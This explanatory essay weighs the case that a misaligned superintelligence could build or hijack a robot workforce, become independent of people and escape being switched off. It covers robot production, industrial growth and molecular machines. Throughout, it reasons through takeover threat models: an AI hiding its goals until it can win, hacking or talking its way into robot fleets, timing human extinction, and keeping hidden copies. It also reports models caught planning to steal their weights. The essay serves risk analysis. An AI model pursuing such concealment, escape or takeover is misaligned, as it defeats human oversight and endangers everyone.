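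Tesla has built robots more slowly than it promised. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 it aimed to make several thousand Optimus robots that year. In the spring of 2026 it was making only a few dozen a week. That rose to several hundred a week in August, but 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results, notes that Tesla published no output figure. The Fremont line has a planned capacity of a million robots a year, and Tesla has started on a larger factory in Texas. Musk now expects a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) points out that nearly everything he announced in December was a target Tesla had yet to meet.

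Tesla keeps most of its robots in-house for testing, training and collecting data. According to Lambert, the few that work in its factories do specific tasks in closely supervised areas. Chinese companies have put humanoids on trial factory lines. Musk warns that many impressive demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in the real world, and in October he promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed.

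General-purpose models have begun to replace such scripts. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, count Google's Gemini Robotics-ER and Nvidia's GR00T N1 among the year's important advances in AI for robots. Another model, π0.5, can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered. Alt and colleagues explain that this ability came from more than web data. The model trained on a mix of data from many kinds of robot, web images and labels written by people. Models of this type still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks and do worse with new objects.

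Drones are the closest machines to a literal robot army. Perlo and colleagues write that AI-controlled drones were already in use as weapons by 2025, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat. Armed forces have the same reason as factory owners to want such machines, and they have a second reason because no soldier dies when a drone is destroyed.

### Software or hardware

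Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's robots "seem to be more bottlenecked on their software than on their hardware", and mention the progress made by training robot-controlling AIs in fast simulations. This matters because a superintelligence could write better software in a data centre, while better hardware takes workshops and time.

Good evidence supports their view. Optimus can't yet generalise from one task to another, and Musk admits that Tesla still has problems with the design of its AI. Tesla's cars collect driving data every day, but it has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them just to practise. Lambert (2026) reported this plan in October in a second article, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, based on the company's earnings call.

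Robot hands are the best evidence on the other side. In 2025 Musk said that the hand and forearm were harder electromechanically than all the rest of the robot. A year later he still considered the hand the main problem. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. Broken fingers don't heal like skin, and a software update can't fix them. Lambert also reports fragile hands, custom gears that may not last, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that can't keep up quality at volume.

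Musk wants to be sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month. Durability affects both how many robots are at work and whether anyone will buy them. A factory making 20,000 robots a week could keep about 5.2 million at work if each lasted five years, but only about 87,000 if each lasted a month. 凤凰网 reports that the cost of making an Optimus is approaching the expected cost of Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless car that Tesla sells for $29,990. If an Optimus cost $30,000 and replaced one worker who earns $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, it would pay for itself in nine months. If it wore out after one month, it would have done about $3,300 worth of work.

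Batteries are a smaller problem, at least indoors. Musk points out that a factory robot can stay plugged in and work around the clock. But the cable limits how far the robot can go, which makes it less useful as a soldier.

So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that software holds robots back, but in late 2026 hardware does too, and it would become the main limit once a superintelligence had solved the software problems. Kokotajlo expects the same, since he thinks superintelligences would learn to operate robots very quickly but that making enough robots would take longer. Alt and colleagues doubt that the learning would be quick. They argue that different physical tasks need different skills, which models will have to learn gradually in real settings, so a clever enough language model couldn't solve robotics as a single problem.

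A superintelligence might well design a better robot hand, but somebody would still have to make it and find out how long it lasts. Testing a thousand copies for a month would reveal little about what breaks in the third year. Many useful machines don't have fingers, though, so the trouble with Optimus's hands is no guide to how soon an AI could run driverless lorries or mining equipment.

### Taking over robots that already exist

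The book's website also suggests that an AI could take control of robots by hacking them or by persuading someone to give it access. This is plausible in general, because owners want to control and update their fleets over a network, and Alt and colleagues warn that a permanent connection is a security risk. Perlo and colleagues add that people can sometimes talk language models into ignoring their safety rules, and that robots which run on these models inherit this weakness.

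Hacking a robot doesn't improve its hardware. Better software might teach it new tasks, but its hands would be just as fragile, and someone could still unplug it. The owner of a stolen fleet would also notice when the robots stopped doing their jobs. An AI that a company has put in charge of its robots avoids these problems and can wait until there are more and better ones. Hacking therefore makes more sense as a last step, or a desperate one, than as a first step.

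### Would more time help?

The simplest objection is that new machines spread slowly even when they work. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalls a robot company whose hardware worked well. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from everywhere, perhaps because they needed engineering work and human maintenance, and the profits were thin. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but the company will still need years to replace most ordinary taxis. Both examples show how machines spread when people are in charge and there is no emergency. They are weaker evidence about Kokotajlo's race, in which governments would accept losses that would ruin a taxi company.

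Only a few companies may make most of the robots, which weakens another objection, that robots have too many owners and makers for a single AI to control them all. If two companies supply three-quarters of the humanoids, a flaw in one company's software, or its decision to run every robot on the same misaligned model, could affect a large share of the world's fleet at once. Having many owners can also make robots harder to switch off. Alt and colleagues note that switching off a fleet might mean sending someone to every warehouse, hospital and home that has a robot.

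The objection that today's robots are nothing like an army is correct. By September 2026, AgiBot and Unitree had together built about 38,000 humanoids, many of which can do only a few tasks. A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow could barely use them to hold territory or run an economy. It would have to rely on people, as Sable does for most of its story.

A long delay would weaken this objection most. If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled that number every year, they would ship a total of 350,000 by the end of 2028 and about 51 million by the end of 2035. Few products keep doubling for ten years, and many of the early robots would have worn out by then, but the number in use would still grow. Slow deployment would also be less reassuring, because it protects people only if superintelligence arrives before the robots do. Time alone would not change the objection about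 many makers, which depends on whether many companies or only a few end up controlling the market.

This creates a problem for the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. If governments halted AI research for thirty years but left the robot factories running, any superintelligence built afterwards would have far more robots available to it. The problem would be smaller if the treaty also covered the general models that steer robots, since companies have little reason to buy millions of machines that can do only one job. Researchers would also have had thirty years to learn how to check an AI's goals before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

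## When an AI could do without people

An AI needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, and in 2026 people supply all of them. Robots that assemble cars can't keep a data centre running. If the AI killed the people it relies on, it would soon stop working. This is the dependence objection, and it is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects a superintelligence to wipe out humanity soon after it appears.

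### Killing the electricians

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied that killing everyone like that would be suicide for the AI, because people run the power plants and replace the countless parts that break. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few companies able to do each step. Much of what their engineers know isn't in any manual, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

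The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar argument in 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, and robots couldn't keep it running because they need people to repair them. The US energy sector alone employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, according to Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026), though an AI supplying only itself could do without many of them.

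Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a young AI like Sable would depend on people, but they expect the dependence to end. They write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the book's website, that a superintelligence "won't just be stuck relying on humans". In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they add that people would just slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant. If they are right, the AI would make itself independent before killing people, so its dependence would only delay extinction unless people used the delay to stop it.

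The delay might also be shorter than the objection implies. When people die, an AI needs only enough chips, power and robots to last until it can build a working chip factory. Suppose its chips fail at random after six years on average. If it started with ten million chips and could manage the rebuilding with 100,000, it would have almost 28 years to make new ones. It would have less time if the chips all wore out at about the same age, and more if it kept some switched off as spares. Electricity would be easier, since people would no longer be using any.

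AI Impacts answers that an AI relying on skills it had never tested would be risking its own future. Most people have good hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn. A commenter on the essay thought it exaggerated such problems because it left out the point of view of an AI trying to solve them.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of failing to rebuild if it acts today, and that chance halves with each year of preparation, but each year also carries a 5 percent risk that people stop it. Its chance of success is 60 percent if it acts now and about 81 percent if it waits three years, and it gains nothing by waiting longer. But if the yearly risk is 30 percent, it does best to act at once. An AI in a hurry might therefore kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, and then have a 40 percent chance of breaking down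 itself. The dependence objection shows that an AI has a strong reason to wait, but not that it will.

### When it might happen

The term "self-sufficient AI" comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which evaluates AI models. She proposed it in January 2026 as a more concrete milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the mental work people do, because people kept arguing about whether AGI already existed. A self-sufficient population of AIs would go on making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". At first it would have to repair its power stations and buildings. Later it would have to replace them, find new raw materials as the old ones ran out, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

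Cotra's test depends on how much people have automated as well as on how clever the AIs are. An AI that could run every power station on Earth would still fail the test if people had kept the maintenance jobs. She doubts people would keep those jobs for long. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

Cotra and Lee debated in Asterisk when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years, and has written that it might happen within five. Lee thinks the chance of it happening within twenty years is less than 10 percent. His median guess is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

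They disagree more about robots than about how intelligent AI will become. Lee would not be surprised if AIs were clever enough within ten years. But he thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near the human body in dexterity, cost or durability, and that a robot is not worth buying if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. He expects it to take another ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable copies. Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks that software holds robots back more than hardware does.

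Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer seems stronger, because chip makers can't keep up with demand and so have good reason to let AIs learn the job from current workers.

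Lee's best argument is that AIs would still need people for the last few percent of the work, which is scattered around the world. He expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and to pay a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or repairing it. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one percent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee therefore doubts that a few thousand people could keep an AI civilisation going, and thinks the number is closer to tens of millions.

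Cotra guesses that today's AIs also depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to work out the number and track it every year. If the number fell to a few thousand, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover. But human extinction in the strict sense requires the number to reach zero, or come close enough that the AI could do the remaining work itself before its equipment failed.

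Cotra and Lee both named signs they would watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoid robots factories make, and how much of the work at power stations and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, people still do. If general-purpose robot control stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would look at the number, cost and durability of humanoids. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but hardly anyone made humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

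By Lee's own test, the fivefold rise in humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 supports Cotra's view, but Tesla's trouble with hands that wear out supports his.

### From the mine to the robot

A robot is mostly metal, motors, batteries and electronics. Mines and smelters supply the metals, and machine tools cut them to shape. The chips begin as very pure quartz from a few specialised mines. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines etch circuits into them. All of this takes electricity, and building power stations takes more metal and machines. The entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, whom Lee quotes in Understanding AI, says of modern tools that each "relies on another layer of tools below them". To be independent, an AI would need robots to run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make more robots.

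Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such a loop could grow. He uses input-output tables, the US government's records of what each industry buys from the others. He calculates from these the fastest growth possible if machines did all the work and the economy used everything it produced to expand. He assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers.

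Robots would be a small part of this economy. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind his article, construction accounts for about a fifth of output and machinery for 17 percent, sixteen times its present share. Making robots accounts for 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. An AI that wanted a robot workforce would put most of its effort into buildings, machine tools and steel.

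A reader who commented on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part, said that many people seem to expect chips to be the bottleneck. The reader doubted that chips would prevent fast growth but wanted to see the question analysed. Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of the equipment the economy would need, and that the economy could make up for their slow construction by building more of them. That is a good answer about cost, but it doesn't address Lee's worry about know-how, because even a cheap chip factory is no use to an AI that can't get it to work.

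Energy sets a firmer limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains it using energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. If the payback time is one year and all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels can't double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else limits production.

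### How fast robots could multiply

Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, would turn one million robots into about one billion. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one a quarter. Reaching the first million would take nearly five doublings from the roughly 38,000 humanoids that AgiBot and Unitree had built by September 2026.

An AI might not need a billion robots to do without people. Suppose 40 million people now keep the world's AIs running and each works 2,000 hours a year. About nine million robots could replace them if the robots worked all 8,760 hours in a year, were equally skilled, and hardly ever broke down.

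Published estimates of the doubling time range from years to days, mostly because they assume different technology. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, covers the widest range. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how much faster Binder's economy could grow if it rearranged existing methods to suit cheap robot labour. An engineer who commented on it proposes making the machines smaller, because many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales.

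| Estimate | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, the world's robots most recently | Ordinary business | 6 years |
| Forethought, first robots made by robots | Today's technology with plentiful AI labour | About 1 year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | Today's methods, with all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 | The same, with some output going to people | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
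| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 3 | Existing methods rearranged for robots | 4 to 8 months |
| Engineer's comment on part 3 | A machine shop at one-fifth scale | About 5 weeks |
| Forethought, eventual limit | Technology as good as physics allows | Days or weeks |

Binder estimates that if labour cost nothing and factories ran day and night, with pauses for maintenance, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computers lowers this to 0.79, and more expensive mining and energy lower it to 0.70. Construction delays bring it down to 0.59, at which the economy doubles in about 1.2 years. The nine-month figure assumes that the factories never stop, even for maintenance.

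Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose machines could double every six months if each started work as soon as it was finished. If each takes a year to install, they double only once a year, because the machines starting work today were built a year ago, when the economy was half the size. With the same delay, machines that could otherwise double every three months would take about eight. Ten doublings would then take almost seven years instead of two and a half. An AI that wanted to grow faster would have to build much faster. There is some room for that, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

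Growth might also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first of these took a year, ten would take about 5.4 years.

Forethought and Binder both arrive at a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks because Binder and a colleague suggested one of Forethought's two methods, as the note acknowledges. That method compares the value of factories with the value of what they make in a year. American manufacturing has about two dollars of equipment and buildings for every dollar of yearly output, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Forethought shortens this because it expects AIs to run factories better than people do.

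All these forecasts of rapid growth also assume that machines have already taken over the work, so they can't resolve Lee's doubts about whether that will happen soon. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, and Binder thinks this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could produce everything, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically. The dispute is therefore about how soon robots can do the jobs, rather than what happens afterwards.

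The change would also have to start from today's economy, which has the wrong mixture of industries. Binder expects that if AGI arrived tomorrow, the economy would need about four years to double its output of electricity, but only two more to double it a second time. Within a few years, factories would go from making almost no robots to making tens of millions. In the meantime, he thinks more people might work in factories than before, because manufacturing would suddenly pay so well.

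Binder isn't much worried about tasks that resist automation. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could survive alone, because the larger economy would still stop if nobody did the tasks left to people. Lee's last one percent may therefore barely slow an industrial boom and still keep every AI in it dependent on people.

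### Machines the size of cells

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could avoid most of this construction. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website, they point out that tiny self-copying factories already exist. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Like all living cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Much the same ribosomes build porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Proteins can also put other materials in place, which is how bodies make bone.

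This is good evidence that machines can copy themselves and build to instructions. But algae only make more algae, and an AI would need small machines that could also make computers and power stations, or make the tools for making them. Forethought raises the same difficulty with bacteria, some of which double within hours but may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. It therefore bases its estimate of the eventual limit on fruit flies, which double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

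Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to improve on the designs of living things. Evolution has to work through small changes that are each useful by themselves, so it can't easily redo a bad design from scratch. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and throat runs down the neck and back up because that was the direct route in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors. Proteins also hold their shape through forces much weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. People have already surpassed nature in many ways, for example with aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

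Their main source for what might come next is *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by Eric Drexler, who studied how machines might build things by moving atoms into place. Yudkowsky and Soares say that factories of this kind could double every hour and join together to build larger structures, including power plants. At that rate, a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram would become a tonne of machines in about sixty hours, if it never ran short of energy or materials.

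Nobody has built such a factory, and Lee doubts that a superintelligence could do it quietly. He notes that a major scientific review in 2006 found that the feasibility of Drexler's approach "cannot be reliably predicted", and in 2023 he knew of no meaningful progress since. Computer chips are the one technology that has advanced a long way at this scale, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. Lee also gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but couldn't build one by himself. The American government needed tens of thousands of people and several years to do it.

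The comparison with chip factories is not quite fair, since algae grow in a pond without factory equipment. If a superintelligence could get cells to do most of the work, it might start with an ordinary laboratory. The Szilard example is stronger, because Szilard had the right idea but lacked most of the knowledge needed to carry it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that molecular machines could be physically possible and still be beyond an early superintelligence. Their best guess is that it could build them, because the problem seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They add that the book's case doesn't depend on this guess, and Sable, the AI in the book's story, takes control without molecular machines. But an AI without them would need mines, factories and years of construction, so people would have much more time if the guess is wrong.

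### Thinking instead of testing

How much of the challenge is cognitive depends on how many experiments it would take. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast would cut the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times as fast. A superintelligence would likewise have to wait for some experimental results, however quickly it thought.

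Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better thinking would also shorten the wait for test results. An AI could find the answer in old data, use a simulation, or run many tests at once. It could design faster equipment, or a device that would work whichever of several theories was true. Engineers did this with the first GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. People can also plan very carefully when each attempt is expensive, as they do with space probes. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, and they did most of the work in the last two years.

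Their favourite example is Einstein. Astronomers first tested his general theory of relativity on new data in 1919, more than three years after he completed it, but careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a good enough mind needs far fewer experiments than people do.

These examples show that intelligence can save a lot of testing, but they don't show that it could replace most of the testing for a new kind of machine. Einstein needed observations of Mercury that astronomers had collected over many years. The genome project still took thirteen years, and its researchers sped it up with better equipment that they had to build and test. Space engineers rely on materials and parts that other people have already tested. Covering both possibilities is also much easier with one uncertainty than with many,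 since twenty yes-or-no uncertainties give more than a million combinations.

Critics of the molecular route say that new materials and devices need long trial and error because small details can ruin them. The rules of atomic physics are well known, but calculating exactly what a large molecule will do among millions of others is usually far too much work, so engineers make approximations and check them against the real thing. AI programs can now often predict a protein's shape, but you can't tell from the shape everything the protein will do in a cell. The internet has no measurements of a molecule that nobody has ever made, so even a very clever AI couldn't find them by reading.

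Suppose a design needs 200 rounds of testing, each depending on the one before, and each round takes half a day. The testing takes a hundred days even if the AI thinks instantly. Running a thousand tests at once in each round would help the AI choose better, but it would save time only if the AI then needed fewer rounds. In the story, Sable's successor develops its molecular machines in about a week, which is enough time for about fourteen such rounds.

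A superintelligence might need only fourteen tests. It could choose parts that behave predictably, avoid any it didn't understand, and would need only one design that worked. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows how much a far better mind could learn from each test. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no example of anyone getting a complicated new machine to work almost entirely by thinking, and until they have one, a week is near the optimistic end of guesses for how quickly the AI could succeed. Months or years of laboratory work seem more likely, which is still fast compared with Lee's fifty years.

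Cotra takes the molecular route seriously for this reason. She told Asterisk that it is hard to set a very low upper limit on its probability. She imagines superintelligent AIs directing people and robots in laboratories until they produce something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. Lee agrees that clever enough AIs would probably find something, but thinks it might take them decades.

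On the factory route, an AI would need a robot army, in the sense of a workforce of millions of machines, before it could do without people. Most would be arms bolted to factory floors, driverless diggers and cranes, and robots that mend other robots, and none would need a weapon. On the molecular route, a laboratory and a few workers might be enough to begin with, and the workers could be human. If that route works, an AI would have little reason to build the robot army in LADbible's headline, though a few hundred robots might still speed up the laboratory work a great deal.

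## Whether people would notice and stop it

A workforce of millions of robots would take years to build, and even a laboratory working on molecular machines would probably need months. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would fail to use that time to find out what the AI is doing and switch it off. They expect the AI to hide its abilities until it can win and to think far faster than its opponents. People would also have to block every one of its plans, because it would need only one to work.

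### Hiding, speed and the off switch

On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the question of whether people could pull the plug by writing, "A smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue." They answer "No" to the question of whether people could exploit the AI's critical weakness.

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the same website, they add that companies dislike switching off data centres that earn them money. When companies caught models planning to steal their own weights, they left the models running because they decided that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived to count.

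Holden Karnofsky compares an AI in hiding to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated attacks that would fail and wait until they can act together. He writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that he expects some warning signs and scattered incidents but doubts that these would make the world give up AI. His scenario doesn't require a superintelligence. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level skills could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more machines.

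A model that gives more answers also has more chances to reveal its real aims. If it gave a billion answers a day and revealed its aims in one of every ten billion, it would do so about every ten days. Somebody would still have to notice that answer among all the other odd things chatbots write, and a cleverer model would slip less often.

Fast thinking helps an AI most after somebody becomes suspicious. Kraus explains that a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person, because electronic switches work so much faster than neurons. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would have about six weeks to think while its engineers held a one-hour meeting about whether to shut it down. But thinking faster wouldn't make a parcel arrive sooner or a robot factory go up faster, so speed matters much more for breaking into computers than for building an army.

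The book compares the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. The regiment would certainly lose, but to weapons that took nearly two centuries to develop and factories to build. A new superintelligence might know how to design such weapons, but it would have no factories to build them.

### What chess can show

Soares's remark about Magnus Carlsen goes back to an early essay by Yudkowsky, *Expected Creative Surprises*, in which the opponent is the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If Yudkowsky could predict all of Kasparov's moves, he would be at least as good a player, because he could make those moves himself. He can't predict the moves, but he can still predict that Kasparov will win.

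Yudkowsky then imagines a second opponent, a computer that picks its moves at random, with probabilities set by his own guesses about Kasparov. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Kasparov would move a certain knight, the computer moves it 10 percent of the time. His forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A surprising move by the computer is probably a blunder, while a surprising move by Kasparov probably means he has seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

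The Kasparov comparison is a good answer to the objection that nobody can predict a takeover without describing how it would happen. But people are confident that Kasparov would win because they know his record and the rules of chess. Both players also start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. There is no record of superintelligences competing against humanity, and people would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the off switch.

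The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, asked how many pieces the chess program Stockfish would have to give up before an ordinary player could beat it. In an even game, titotal's estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected results. The chess master Larry Kaufman estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 points. A queen is worth roughly nine pawns, or 1,800 points, so without its queen an engine rated 3,500 would play like someone rated 1,700, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 would score about 99 percent against it. This estimate is crude, because a strong engine can set traps even when it is behind, but no engine could win with only a king left.

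The real world also hides information from both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argues that someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still find it hard to make a better weather forecast for a single day a year from now. The commenter concludes that intelligence may help only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. That would matter a great deal if an AI's plan depended on a lucky guess. But an AI could look for plans that work under most conditions, and it might find options that people don't know are possible.

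The point about unequal pieces also has a weakness, because the AI can choose when to start the conflict. If it is at a disadvantage today, it can go on being helpful while companies give it data centres and robots. So the chess comparison works only if the AI can hide its intentions for long enough, and we can't learn from chess whether it can.

According to a commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts for the sake of argument that a misaligned superintelligence exists. He then questions, one at a time, whether biotechnology, hacking or persuasion would let it kill everyone, and finds each "far from a slam dunk". The commenter replies that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method. It might, but nobody can estimate the odds of a method that nobody has described. Buterin's doubts should lower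 a reader's confidence somewhat, though they can't settle the matter.

### Chains and routes

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website that "when almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable". They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories to show how many pathways lead to ruin. But even a hundred wouldn't show that almost all pathways end that way, because someone would also have to count the pathways on which people catch the AI early.

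Their critics tend to think of a takeover as a chain. In the robot scenario, the chain might have six steps:

1. The AI acquires goals that its makers didn't choose.
2. It passes their tests.
3. Companies put it in charge of robots.
4. Factories build enough robots.
5. The robots learn to run the mines, factories and power stations without people.
6. Nobody finds out and stops the AI before then.

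If each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, all six happen about 53 percent of the time. If the AI instead has five independent routes to a takeover, each with a 30 percent chance of success, at least one works about 83 percent of the time. Several unlikely routes can therefore be more dangerous together than a single route that requires a series of likely steps.

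Routes to a takeover are probably not independent, however, because most of them require the AI to stay hidden until it is ready. In the table, each of the five routes still has a 30 percent chance overall, but all five fail if people discover the AI.

| Chance that the AI stays hidden | Chance that each route works if it does | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| Routes don't depend on hiding | 30% | 83% |
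| 80% | 37.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

Adding more routes wouldn't help much, because an AI with a 50 percent chance of staying hidden can't have more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

Links between steps can also make the whole chain more likely to succeed. An AI that can fool its testers can probably fool a bank. If people estimate each of six steps separately at 90 percent and multiply, they get 53 percent. But if a single ability decided all six, the AI would complete the chain 90 percent of the time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy" in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

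Scott Alexander thinks the chain is a reasonable way to argue against the danger, but that it proves less than people hope. On Astral Codex Ten he writes that it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full nightmare within ten years below 5 or 10 percent. Six steps at 60 percent each still multiply to nearly 5 percent.

The robot army in the headlines depends on every step succeeding. Even if companies build the robots openly, the AI has to hide its goals until they are finished. The many-routes argument fits a later stage better, when an AI already has copies running in several places that people don't know about. Discovering one copy or one plan would then leave the others intact. So the argument is weakest for the period when people could most easily stop the AI.

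### Sudden or gradual progress

Whether people could catch an AI in that period depends partly on how quickly AIs improve. The philosopher Will MacAskill expects weaker systems to help with the stronger ones that follow. In a review of the book posted on X, which Bensinger quotes, MacAskill argues that people would first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level. With its help, they would work on one at human level, then on a slightly better one, and so on, so whether people could align a strong superintelligence by themselves isn't the useful question. He thinks the book skips this period, in which people could use huge amounts of AI labour and learn what the first superintelligences would be like.

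MacAskill takes the danger seriously. He suggests a range of 1 to 40 percent for the chance of an AI takeover, and recommends many technical and political measures that would each help a bit. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. If each stage in his plan takes a year's worth of progress, people would have about ten to seventeen weeks for each. He also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill cites, warns that changes would come far faster than human institutions can handle, leaving no time for slow trial and error.

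Alexander has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about why they expect a single AI to become dangerous too fast for anyone to notice, and he still doesn't understand their reasons. Kraus guesses that they are thinking of how human intelligence far surpassed chimpanzee intelligence once human brains had grown several times larger.

Bensinger says the book doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. He describes the Sable story as gradual, because Sable is stuck at about human level for most of it. The sixteen-hour test run was based on the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that had just done unexpectedly well on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Bensinger thought proving the Riemann hypothesis was a good guess for the next advance of that size. Alpöge and Claude then proved it years before forecasters expected. Advances like these can seem sudden to people outside a company even when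 they look gradual to those inside it.

Bensinger doubts that gradual progress would save anyone. He compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also imagines someone who says their general can't stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. The general's behaviour with ten soldiers is little evidence of what he will do once he has enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website. An AI that people can safely test operates in different conditions from the first one that could defeat them. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth. Such probes sometimes work the first time, but their designers have theories that AI researchers lack.

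Gradual progress helps a lot against a fault that is present early, but very little against one that appears only at the end. Suppose that twenty successive AI models all want to take over, and testers have a one-in-five chance of catching each. They would catch at least one about 99 percent of the time. If a single jump replaced those twenty models, the testers would have only a one-in-five chance. But suppose an AI starts to want power only when it could get it, as a general might start plotting only after the last battalion arrives. Then all the earlier tests would find nothing, however good they were.

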